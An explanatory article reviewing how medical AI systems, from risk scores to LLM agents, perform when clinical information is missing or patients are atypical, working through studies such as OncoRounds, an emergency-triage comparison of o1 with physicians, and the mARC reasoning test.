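# How medical AI performs when information is scarce and the unexpected happens

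## What is being asked, and what a reader needs to know first

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from past patients, medical images or medical texts and applies them to new cases. It can estimate a patient's risk of a dangerous infection, look for disease in a photograph of the eye, or answer a doctor's question about a drug. Developers usually test it on cases with a fairly complete record and a settled answer. But doctors also treat patients who arrive without a medical history or whose illness matches no textbook description, and they sometimes have to work during drug shortages or after an earthquake has destroyed the hospital.

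Many clinicians expect AI to fail when information is scarce and the unexpected happens. Francisco Torres, a Florida physician who treats spine pain, argues in *Human Doctors Still Have an Advantage Over Machine Medicine*, an undated essay for the doctors' network Doximity, that doctors can improvise but "today's AI cannot be trusted to improvise when lives are at stake". His main example is Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, where his team worked in a small clinic with no mains power and a generator that could not run the sterilisers. Somebody thought of swishing every instrument in a bucket of betadine, an iodine antiseptic, and the team then amputated crushed limbs with hand saws.

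The Star-Bulletin's *Foreign doctors are haunted by Haitians they couldn't aid* (2010) supports this picture, describing doctors who used hacksaws, sterilised with vodka and made tourniquets from rubber gloves. The story shows that doctors improvised, but nobody in that clinic had an AI system to try, so we can't tell from it what one would have suggested.

### How the systems produce an answer

A risk score turns a patient's record into a number. Undark (2024) carries a physician's plain account of how doctors use one: in go a heart rate, an age or a measure of liver function, and out comes the chance of a blood clot in the lungs or of a heart attack in the next decade. To build a score, developers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and a computer searches for the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. In a common form, logistic regression, the risk is

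p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement from the patient, and each b is a weight calculated from the old records. Newer scores replace the simple sum with a more complex formula, but the output is still a probability, and the hospital still chooses the threshold that triggers an alert. US officials classify such scores as "predictive AI", a category that ranges from early disease detection to predicting who will miss an appointment, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*.

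An image classifier passes a grid of pixel values through many layers of numerical filters. During training, the computer adjusts the filters until the output agrees with the labels specialists have given the images. Google's computer scientists and doctors at the Aravind Eye Hospital in India developed a classifier for diabetic eye disease from millions of retinal scans, according to Medicine@Brown's *Doc in the Machine*. Another, IDx-DR, was the first AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to diagnose the disease on the spot without a specialist checking the result, according to AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*. Imaging tools make up 1,039 of the roughly 1,300 AI devices the FDA has authorized, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). A classifier can only return the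 labels its developers gave it. If those labels are "diabetic eye disease" and "no diabetic eye disease", it has to assign one of them even when the eye has a tumour.

A large language model (LLM) learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. Its developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers. Given a prompt, it produces a reply one fragment at a time. Reasoning models are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. The LLM tool that American doctors use most is OpenEvidence. A doctor types in symptoms, and the tool returns a summary of the most likely diagnoses, followed by those most dangerous to miss, with links to research articles (Miami Herald, *Have a thorny medical question?*). It is "retrieval-augmented", meaning that it fetches papers after receiving a question and uses them to help compose the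 answer. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 of its citations and did not confirm that any were invented, but they did not examine whether the references supported the answers.

An agent is an AI system, now often an LLM with tools, that takes a series of actions and reacts to the results. For example, it might order a blood test, read the result, and use it to choose the next test. The distinction between chatbots and agents is becoming less clear. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes one model that runs extra rounds of searching and is likely to ask the doctor for clarification, and another that spends about five minutes on a report for a complex case.

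### How widely clinicians use them

The first large count of clinicians' use of medical AI appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users of OpenEvidence in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that physicians made up 556,200 of the roughly 952,000 clinicians in the study, and that about a third of their queries concerned treatment and management, against 13.9% for diagnosis. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data. Doctors often asked about matters outside their own specialty, with the share of such queries ranging from 35% among cancer and blood specialists to 88% among emergency doctors, according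 to Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The emergency figure is understandable, since emergency patients can have any condition. But a doctor asking about an unfamiliar field is presumably less likely to notice a wrong answer.

Surveys give a broader but vaguer picture. The headline 81% in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) counts "awareness or use". In the same survey, 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The newest official figure for risk scores is from 2024, when 71% of hospitals had predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office. These figures all describe American medicine. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European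 Union and Britain in 2026, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which also reports that the tool received more than 42 million questions in one month. Despite that traffic, a preprint review, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found only 11 studies of it.

### What a test score measures

Before releasing a risk score or a classifier, developers normally hold back part of their data, train the system on the rest, and count how often it is right on the held-back part. This is a fair test only of performance on more cases of the same sort. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases in the data a system was trained on. For a pneumonia score trained on one city hospital's records, it might include mostly people over 60 and hardly any pregnant women. A case unlike those in the training data is *out-of-distribution*, as a newborn's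 chest X-ray would be for a classifier trained only on adults.

A system's accuracy can depend heavily on how closely new cases resemble old ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95% of patients have the common form of a disease and a system gets 96% of them right, while 5% have an uncommon form and it gets 40% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 93%. If an epidemic then makes the two forms equally common, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 68%, even though the software has not changed. If a third form appears that was absent from the old data, the test provides no accuracy figure for it, so the overall accuracy can't be calculated.

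LLMs are tested differently, often with examinations, but a similar caution applies. TechTarget reports that in OpenEvidence's own tests, its newest model correctly answered all 660 questions in a set styled on the US medical licensing examination, and three general-purpose rivals scored above 99%. An examiner makes sure that each such question has an answer and includes the facts needed to reach it, but neither is certain on a ward. OpenEvidence also cautions that these tests measure models working alone, whereas doctors use the tools to aid their own judgement.

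Accuracy alone also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes, so researchers report two other figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags. If 100 patients on a ward have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the alert goes off for 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag. If the ward has 900 other patients and the alert stays off for 810 of them, its specificity is 90%. Of the 170 alerts in total, 80 are real, a little under half. Now suppose sepsis becomes rarer, so that only 10 patients in 1,000 have it, while both percentages stay the same. There would be 8 real alerts and 99 false ones. A nurse used to about half the alerts being real would find that only about one in 13 is.

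*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a score gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying within a month. If the score is well calibrated, about 20 of them will die in that time. If only 5 do, it is badly calibrated, even if it ranks patients in the right order of risk. A doctor deciding whether to act on a system's answer relies heavily on its calibration.

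The last term, *knowledge cut-off*, applies mainly to LLMs and means the date after which nothing was included in a model's training data. In May 2026, Doctors Without Borders was preparing a large-scale response to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to the charity's *Haiti* page. A model with a 2025 cut-off has no training data about that outbreak. It may suggest malaria as the likely diagnosis for a feverish traveller from the region unless the doctor mentions Ebola or the tool retrieves a recent report, if one has been written.

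### Four hardships

"The unexpected" covers at least four problems: facts are missing, the patient is atypical, the world has changed since training, or there is no known next step. People often cite evidence about one as if it applied to another. An older op-ed, written partly by Harvard and Microsoft researchers and summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, already listed incomplete records and a mismatch between training data and real patients as separate technical problems.

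The first difficulty is missing facts. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026), the Yale neurologist Lee Schwamm describes a patient who says that he woke up dizzy yesterday, that his arm was "dead" and that he had trouble speaking. Dizzy could mean faint or that the room was spinning, and a dead arm could be numb or weak. Schwamm can prick the arm with a pin to find out, but he says a chatbot works only from the data it is given and cannot extract more. That is slightly overstated, since some tools now return questions of their own, but a person still has to do the pin test. Clinicians also notice things without looking for them. In *Why AI Can’t Replace Your Doctor*, Ofri describes glancing at a patient she has known for years and realising at once that something is wrong, which may never reach the record or the prompt.

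In both of those cases, someone could collect the missing fact. Information scarcity in the strict sense, where nobody can get the facts in time, is closer to a case in *Medical Technology Makes Doctors Less Skillful. Should You Care?* (Qureshi, 2024). A man arrived unresponsive from the street at an Ann Arbor hospital. He did not speak after he woke, and the staff did not know who he was. A chatbot that asks excellent questions could do well with Schwamm's patient but learn nothing from this man. It could also ask the feverish traveller every right question and still leave out Ebola because of its training cut-off date.

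An atypical patient is hard to diagnose even with a full record. Suppose a 45-year-old woman is having a heart attack with nausea and an aching jaw but no chest pain. Her history is complete, the tests are available and the treatment is standard, but her case is difficult because most heart attacks in the training data look different. An LLM might well diagnose her correctly, since textbooks describe such cases, and then misjudge an ordinary heart attack when the blood test is missing and the prompt doesn't mention that it is. Conversely, a retinal classifier may handle a blurred photograph, which is a kind of missing information, but report "no diabetic eye disease" for an eye with a rare tumour, which is correct but of no use to the patient.

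A model can be wrong about ordinary patients when conditions have changed since it was built. Suppose a score for predicting death from pneumonia was based on records made before a better treatment arrived. It now overstates everyone's risk, even though each chart is complete and each patient typical. This is *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Hospital sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020 are a well-known example. Staff can often fix the problem by refitting the score to recent records. Refitting does almost nothing for the woman with the aching jaw, because one odd case among thousands barely changes the model's weights.

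In the remaining case, Haiti, the crushed limb was easy to recognise and typical of an earthquake, and no new surgical discovery was needed to see that it had to be amputated. A system could get all of that right and still recommend an operating theatre with sterile instruments when there was none. An LLM might also suggest the bucket of antiseptic but miss the next unusual heart attack. Whether LLMs produce workable improvisations needs to be tested, and Torres does not report having done so.

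The case is less tidy in Torres's own earlier account, *From pain management to Port au Prince* (2024), where he writes that doctors are rarely taught to improvise and that he felt out of his depth. One surgeon on the team had packed a bone saw for field amputations, and field medics had to teach Torres to treat patients with oral rehydration solution and antibiotics, which his training had not covered. Clinicians have something like a training distribution too, and much of what was unprecedented for a pain specialist from Florida was routine for the medics. So anyone testing whether an LLM can improvise has to check first whether the procedure is already in a field medicine manual, because the LLM may well have learned it there.

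## Deciding when facts are missing

A doctor may lack a fact because nobody has asked for it, because nobody can get it, or because it does not exist yet. A question would have helped with Schwamm's dizzy patient, but not with the silent man in Ann Arbor. A blood culture taken at noon has no result at one o'clock because any bacteria in it have not had time to grow, so the doctor has to decide what to do in the meantime.

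In most tests of LLMs, facts are missing only because nobody has asked for them yet. The researchers hold a complete file and release items from it, often only when the model requests them. Such a test can show whether a model asks good questions, but it gives only indirect evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic whose laboratory has closed, where it couldn't get laboratory results even by asking for them.

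### What a missing fact costs

Suppose a patient with a fever has a 30% chance of a bacterial infection. Treatment gains 4 units of health if the patient is infected and costs 1 unit, in side effects, if not. Without a test, the doctor can treat everyone like this or nobody. Treating nobody yields 0, and treating everyone yields, on average,

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units per patient.

Now add a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Out of 100 such patients, 27 of the 30 infected ones test positive, and so do 14 of the 70 others. Treating only the positives yields

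0.27 × 4 − 0.14 × 1 = 0.94 units per patient.

The difference, 0.44 units per patient, is the test's *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding with the test instead of without it.

The gain comes entirely from patients whose treatment changes because of the result. Treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection, p, is above 20%, because 4 × p is then greater than 1 × (1 − p). A negative result lowers the chance from 30% to about 5% (3 patients in 59), so the doctor withholds treatment. If the chance had started at 80%, a negative result would have lowered it only to 33%, and the doctor would have treated the patient anyway, so losing the test would have done no harm.

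Delay can also make a test not worth doing. If the result takes two days and waiting halves the benefit of treatment, testing first yields 0.27 × 2 − 0.14, or 0.40, which is less than the 0.5 from treating everyone immediately.

When nobody can get more facts, a well-calibrated probability is more useful than a correct first guess. Without the test, the right decision is to treat, even though the patient probably isn't infected. If a system correctly gave "no infection" as the most likely answer but put the chance of infection at 15% instead of 30%, the doctor would withhold treatment and lose the 0.5 units.

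### Whether models ask for what they need

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested how well models ask for information. They wrote 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and ran 32 LLMs through them in a benchmark called OncoRounds. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit with basic tests, a ward round that adds scans and biopsies, and a final round that adds genetic results and the full treatment history. At each turn, a model could request one item in its own words or commit to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Another LLM, run five times, then marked each element of the answer as correct, partly correct (half credit) or incorrect.

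The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% and the worst 40.2%, with a mean of 56.3%. Models were better at naming the diagnosis (66.6% on average) than at listing plausible alternatives (43.6%). They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where several requested just one or two items before answering. Of the 323 attempts that began with a wrong or partly right diagnosis, 212 (65.6%) never reached a fully correct one. About 15% of all requests were for results not yet available in that round, the benchmark's closest equivalent to facts that do not exist yet.

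Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by a failure to seek information, not by a lack of medical knowledge. Their chief evidence is that models which obtained more of the available data also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't show that asking more caused the higher scores. A more capable model is likely to ask better questions and interpret the answers better. A direct test would be to give the complete file to the models that obtained the least data and see how far their scores rose.

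The share of data requested is also a crude measure, because it counts every item equally and some results can't change a decision, as the fever example shows. This is only a partial defence of the models, because the items they didn't request in the last round included genetic results that determine the choice of treatment.

The last round also set a stricter standard. In one case of relapsed leukaemia, models correctly named a precursor disease in the first round and acute myeloid leukaemia in the third, but got only partial credit because they omitted the full subtype and risk category. The paper therefore says that 26 of the 29 diagnoses that were right at the start of that case deteriorated. Across all the cases, the share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% in the first round to 11.6% in the last. So the 65.6% mostly describes incomplete diagnoses, not models repeating the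 wrong disease. Incomplete diagnoses still matter in blood cancer, where treatment depends on the subtype. But the paper also overstates the pattern in saying that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, since its own counts give 65.6% against 49.2%.

According to the abstract, scores for the quality of the models' reasoning "decorrelated from accuracy", but in the results the two have a correlation of 0.56 across the 17 models whose full reasoning was visible. Still, 91% of the written reasoning passed a quality threshold while accuracy was far lower, so a doctor shouldn't take a well-argued answer as a sign that the model has looked at enough of the record.

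No physicians took the OncoRounds cases, so we can't tell whether a haematologist would score 70% or 95% on them. The paper's comparison with novice doctors rests on earlier research into diagnostic errors, such as anchoring on a first impression, which is related to the Einstellung effect (persisting with a familiar solution when the case needs a different one). The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones tended to do better, so 68% is unlikely to be the "ceiling" that Braitsch and colleagues suggest.

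An agent did better in a simulated emergency. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a training simulator in which a virtual patient can get worse while the player thinks. They treat the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, which means that the patient's true condition is hidden, each observation changes the probabilities of the possible conditions, and each action takes time or money. This is the fever example repeated many times, with a patient who changes between steps.

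The researchers ran the agent 60 times on each of four cases: low blood sugar, pneumonia, stroke and heart failure. They compared it with 14,691 runs from student accounts and with one emergency physician. In the simplest case, low blood sugar at home, the agent succeeded every time and took 177 seconds on average, while the students succeeded 94.9% of the time and averaged 285 seconds. The agent used about 13 steps, but the physician needed six, having recognised the problem from the monitoring and treated it at once. Meincke and colleagues report that the agent matched or beat the students on completion, time and diagnosis across the four cases. It ordered the most informative tests early and its confidence was well calibrated, but it talked to the patient less than the humans did.

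Asking for information is much easier in the simulator than in OncoRounds, which may be why the result looks opposite. The simulator has a menu of available questions and tests, while the OncoRounds models had to come up with each request themselves. Its four conditions are also common, and treating them didn't require knowing a genetic subtype. The comparison with humans is loose because the researchers knew nothing about the students' training, and some students may have changed the time limit. The simulator also supplies the tests on its menu, so the study doesn't show what the agent would do if a test were unavailable, for example because the X-ray machine was broken.

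People who consult chatbots leave facts out as well. In a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. Participants using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Many users typed only part of the story, but some also failed to act on a correct suggestion, so missing facts explain only part of the drop. The participants had every fact in front of them, so the chatbots lacked facts because users didn't share them or the chatbots didn't ask, not because the facts were unavailable.

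### Early guesses and final answers

The finding most often quoted against LLMs when information is scarce comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, starting with the history and moving through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models received the information for each stage without having to request it, even if they had failed at an earlier one.

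All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. But they failed more than 80% of the time on the early *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions a doctor should consider. In the release, Rao attributes these failures to the open-ended start of a case, "when there isn't much information".

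The 80% figure depends heavily on the marking. The questions asked the models to select every correct option, and a model got full credit only if it included all of them and nothing else. A model that judged each option correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, would fail about 80% of eight-option questions, because it would get all eight judgements right only 0.82⁸, or about 20%, of the time. When Rao and colleagues analysed accuracy in a statistical model instead, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points, which is still a real weakness but a less severe one than the 80% figure suggests.

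Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off to test the base models, which probably lowered the scores. Their cases were publicly available, so some may have been in the training data, which may have raised the scores. They did not compare the models with clinicians and write that they did not design the study to do so.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 76 patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Two experienced physicians and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, received the same written information and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from o1. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact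 diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1's lead over the physicians was greater while information was still incomplete. At triage, when the least information is available, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, against 42 and 38 for the physicians. At the next stage it diagnosed 55 correctly, against 47 and 40, which is about the same lead. The lead roughly halved at admission. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, which is a slightly stronger claim than these results support, but the results do count against the idea that LLMs need a full record to be useful.

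In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the triage file was short, but it included a nurse's note and even a presumptive diagnosis, along with age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. All the patients went on to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample excludes everyone the hospital sent home. The two physicians were internists, and emergency doctors might have done better at triage. The graders had settled the final diagnoses themselves. They gave an unanswered case zero, so abstention (declining to answer when too unsure) could not raise a score.

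Independent experts raise further reservations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the task was a written second opinion, not live decision-making. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that nobody analysed where the model fails, for example whether its mistakes cluster among older patients or those with atypical symptoms.

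A smaller experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is less favourable to the model. In 18 teaching cases, they measured the share of dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses that appeared on the list at triage. The median for o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, was 92%, not significantly higher than for doctors or the older GPT-4. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

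Some evidence suggests that a model can do well with less information than doctors have. Google researchers gave their diagnostic LLM, AMIE, only the patient's history from more than 300 published case conferences, while doctors also saw the test results. AMIE was still more likely to list the correct diagnosis than doctors working unassisted, according to NEJM Clinician. But the people who wrote the histories already knew the diagnoses, and writers in that position tend to keep the details that turned out to matter, which a triage nurse can't yet identify.

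A model that diagnoses well may still choose tests badly. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good, while OncoRounds faulted models for ordering too few. In both cases, the model misjudges the value of information. It either wastes time and money on results that can't change the treatment or misses results that could.

### Judging how much a new fact matters

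A doctor who learns a new fact has to decide how much to revise their judgment. Brodeur and colleagues tested a newer model on this with five primary-care cases, asking it to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more than those of either model. However, a clear numerical test result is a relatively easy kind of new information to weigh.

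Medical educators assess less clear-cut judgements with *script concordance tests*. A student might read about a breathless patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung, learn that the patient has just come off a long flight, and rate how much more or less likely the clot now seems. There is no single correct answer. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts. If six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely" and three choose "much more likely", the usual scoring method gives full credit for the first answer and half credit for the second.

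According to *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, the uncertainty in these tests can come from missing information or from a lack of evidence-based recommendations. In the second case, a doctor may know everything about the patient and still have no guideline to follow.

McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions for LLMs in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. The questions came from ten international datasets in several specialties, and the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The models did better than medical students but worse than residents and fully qualified physicians, Pittman writes in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results against senior residents to overconfidence.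 McCoy says in ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* that advanced models often give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the patient's information changes.

These models were from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for newer ones. Scoring by agreement with experts makes sense for students, who are learning to think like experts, but a panel can be wrong, and nobody checks its answers against what happened to a patient. A model that disagrees with the panel is probably misjudging the evidence, but the score alone doesn't prove it.

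### How all of these results can be true

Brodeur's and Rao's results conflict partly because the two studies mark answers differently. Suppose a patient at triage has a clot in the lung, and a model lists the clot, pneumonia, a heart attack and two unlikely conditions. Brodeur's graders would give that list top marks because it contains the right answer, but Rao's would give it nothing if either unlikely condition was missing from the answer key. A model could therefore outscore the Boston physicians and still fail most of Rao's early questions.

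A low score is also hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in a third of patients, but the physicians missed it in nearly half. OncoRounds and Rao's study have no such comparison. They show that LLMs make many errors, which matters to anyone planning to use them without supervision, but not that doctors would have done better.

Listing diseases that fit a few facts is also a different task from choosing which fact to gather next. Knowing many diseases helps with the first task, and LLMs have learned from far more medical text than any doctor could read. A system choosing the next fact has to compare tests without knowing their results. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that training mostly on complete cases makes LLMs worse at this, because those cases don't include the active gathering of information. That is plausible, though the simulator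 results show that a model can do it when the options are on a menu and the conditions are common.

None of these experiments settles how medical AI performs when information is severely scarce. The Boston triage test comes closest, because neither the doctors nor the AI could ask for more information, but the researchers asked for a list of diagnoses, not a treatment decision. In the fever example, a list headed by "viral illness" would be right for most patients but would leave open whether to give antibiotics. A better test would remove a laboratory result from real cases, tell both doctors and models that nobody can obtain it, and score their treatment choices by expected benefit and harm.

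### Rules that need only a few facts

Another way to cope with thin data is to use a rule that needs little of it. In the 1990s Lee Green and David Mehr studied such a rule at a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending most patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. If the electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, shows a particular change, the patient goes to coronary care. If it doesn't, and chest pain isn't the main complaint, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. The doctor checks everyone else for a few further warning signs, and any one of them sends the patient to coronary care. In a small set of patients, this rule identified heart attacks better than the doctors' own decisions or a more complex statistical formula.

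Ignoring some information can improve predictions. The usual explanation is that a formula with many weights needs many past patients to estimate them. With too few patients, the weights partly reflect chance patterns in the old records that don't recur in new patients. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared a standard regression formula with a rule that relied on the single best cue available, using 20 mostly non-medical data sets. The formula fitted the known data slightly better (77% correct against 75%), but the simple rule did better on new data (71% against 68%). These margins are small, and they tend to shrink or reverse as the data grow.

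This argument applies best to risk scores built from a small hospital's records. It applies less clearly to LLMs, which learn from enormous amounts of text and make other kinds of mistakes, such as stopping too soon or overrating a trivial detail. The more practical advantage of a few-cue rule is that its designers can restrict it to facts that are nearly always available, such as a pulse or a breathing rate. The rule still fails if one of its facts is missing, as the Michigan rule does in a clinic without an electrocardiogram machine.

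None of the LLM studies above compared an LLM with a few-cue rule, so they don't show which performs better when information is scarce. The comparison would be easy to run because the Boston triage files already contain vital signs and a main complaint, the kind of facts such rules use. The researchers would have to ask for a decision, such as how urgently to treat the patient, because these rules choose an action rather than name a disease.

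## Patients who do not fit the usual pattern

A woman whose heart attack causes nausea and an aching jaw is an *atypical* patient. Her disease is well known, but most people with her symptoms have something else, and the facts that settle her diagnosis count against that more common explanation.

An atypical patient is hard to diagnose because a more familiar diagnosis keeps the doctor or the model from using knowledge they already have. Rare and new diseases are hard for different reasons. A doctor may miss Wilson's disease, an inherited build-up of copper, even in a patient with every textbook sign, because she has never seen a case. A new disease, such as Covid-19 in December 2019, isn't in the textbook yet.

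Atypical patients account for a substantial share of outpatient visits and are more likely to be misdiagnosed, according to *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (2024). Researchers have tested how LLMs handle such cases by inventing unusual patients or altering ordinary exam questions.

### The Einstellung effect

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people had to measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21, and then pour off 3 twice. The same method solved the next few problems. A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the longer method kept using it, while people who had not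 practised it usually found the shorter one.

Luchins also set a problem that the recipe could not solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe gives 42, but the answer is 28 − 3. Many people who had practised the recipe got stuck. This is the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. An atypical patient is more like this problem than the ones where the recipe works but is slow, because the familiar answer is wrong.

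An LLM could acquire something similar from its training. In medical writing, a description of a drowsy patient on blood thinners is very often followed by a brain bleed and an urgent scan. An exception that appears once in a million pages hardly affects what the model learns. When a prompt contains both the familiar cue and the exception, the model's answer may follow the cue. This mechanism is plausible, but a wrong answer on a test doesn't prove that it caused the error.

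Sticking with the common answer is also often correct. Suppose that among young men with sudden chest pain, nine have a collapsed lung for every one with a blood clot in the lung. If another fact about a patient is three times as common with a clot as with a collapsed lung, the odds of a clot rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and a collapsed lung is still the better guess. The fact would have to be more than nine times as common to change the answer. A fair test of whether a model fixates on the common answer therefore has to include a fact strong enough to reverse the odds.

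### Questions written as traps

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC, in the style of the US medical licensing examination for *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. In some, the decisive fact allows no exceptions. One describes a lethargic 40-year-old who takes the blood thinners warfarin and aspirin and has the invented "Nobrain syndrome", a complete absence of the brain. The tempting wrong answers are to scan for a brain bleed or reverse the blood thinners. Since a person with no brain can't have a brain bleed, the right answer is to obtain more history. GPT-4o chose to reverse the blood thinners.

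Other questions give a reading near a familiar danger threshold for a patient whose normal reading is unusual. In one, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station, with a usual blood pressure of about 90/60, appears to be asleep with a pressure of 75/59 and a slow pulse. GPT-4o recommended norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, but the right answer is to try to wake him. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, a habit that OncoRounds found lacking in the models it tested.

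The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and three physicians voted on whether each was reasonable for a medical graduate. Five physicians then took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. In the February 2025 version of the study, the best models were Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. The version Kim and colleagues published that November added DeepSeek-R1 at 52% and DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. All the models scored significantly below the physicians, and several did no better than guessing, which would give about 20%.

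The researchers measured a model's confidence by asking it each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and counting how often the answers agreed. A model that gave the same answer every time counted as fully confident. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were more so.

Among 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine, inconsistent on three and consistently wrong on eight. It answered each of those eight correctly in no more than four of 15 attempts, so a doctor who asked the same question again as a check would usually have received another wrong answer.

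Kim and colleagues argue that these firm answers are evidence against flaws in the test, because an ambiguous question should produce less firm answers. This reasoning holds for ambiguous questions, but a question with the wrong answer marked as correct would also produce firm answers that are scored as errors. They did inspect the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians missed and found no systematic fault.

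At least one of the published examples is slightly questionable. A four-year-old boy, born without a left arm and with his right arm amputated below the elbow, has broken legs and a blood pressure of 55/30. The answer marked correct is to start fluids. o1 made a bad mistake by choosing to recheck the pressure on his forehead, justifying this with special paediatric cuffs that do not exist. But the boy still has his right upper arm, where a cuff normally goes, so the original reading may have been more reliable than the researchers assume.

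Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such patients are unlikely to turn up in a real clinic. They distinguish mARC, which requires unusual reasoning, from tests of rare diseases, which involve unusual content. The case of the woman with the aching jaw falls between the two, because it requires giving enough weight to an inconvenient test result but no strict logical deduction.

### The same test a year later

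The group ran mARC again on newer models, set to their highest reasoning effort. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, compared with 66% for the physicians. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast also did not differ significantly from the physicians'. GPT-5.1 avoided the forehead mistake, and the newer reasoning models were generally better calibrated, although some overconfidence remained.

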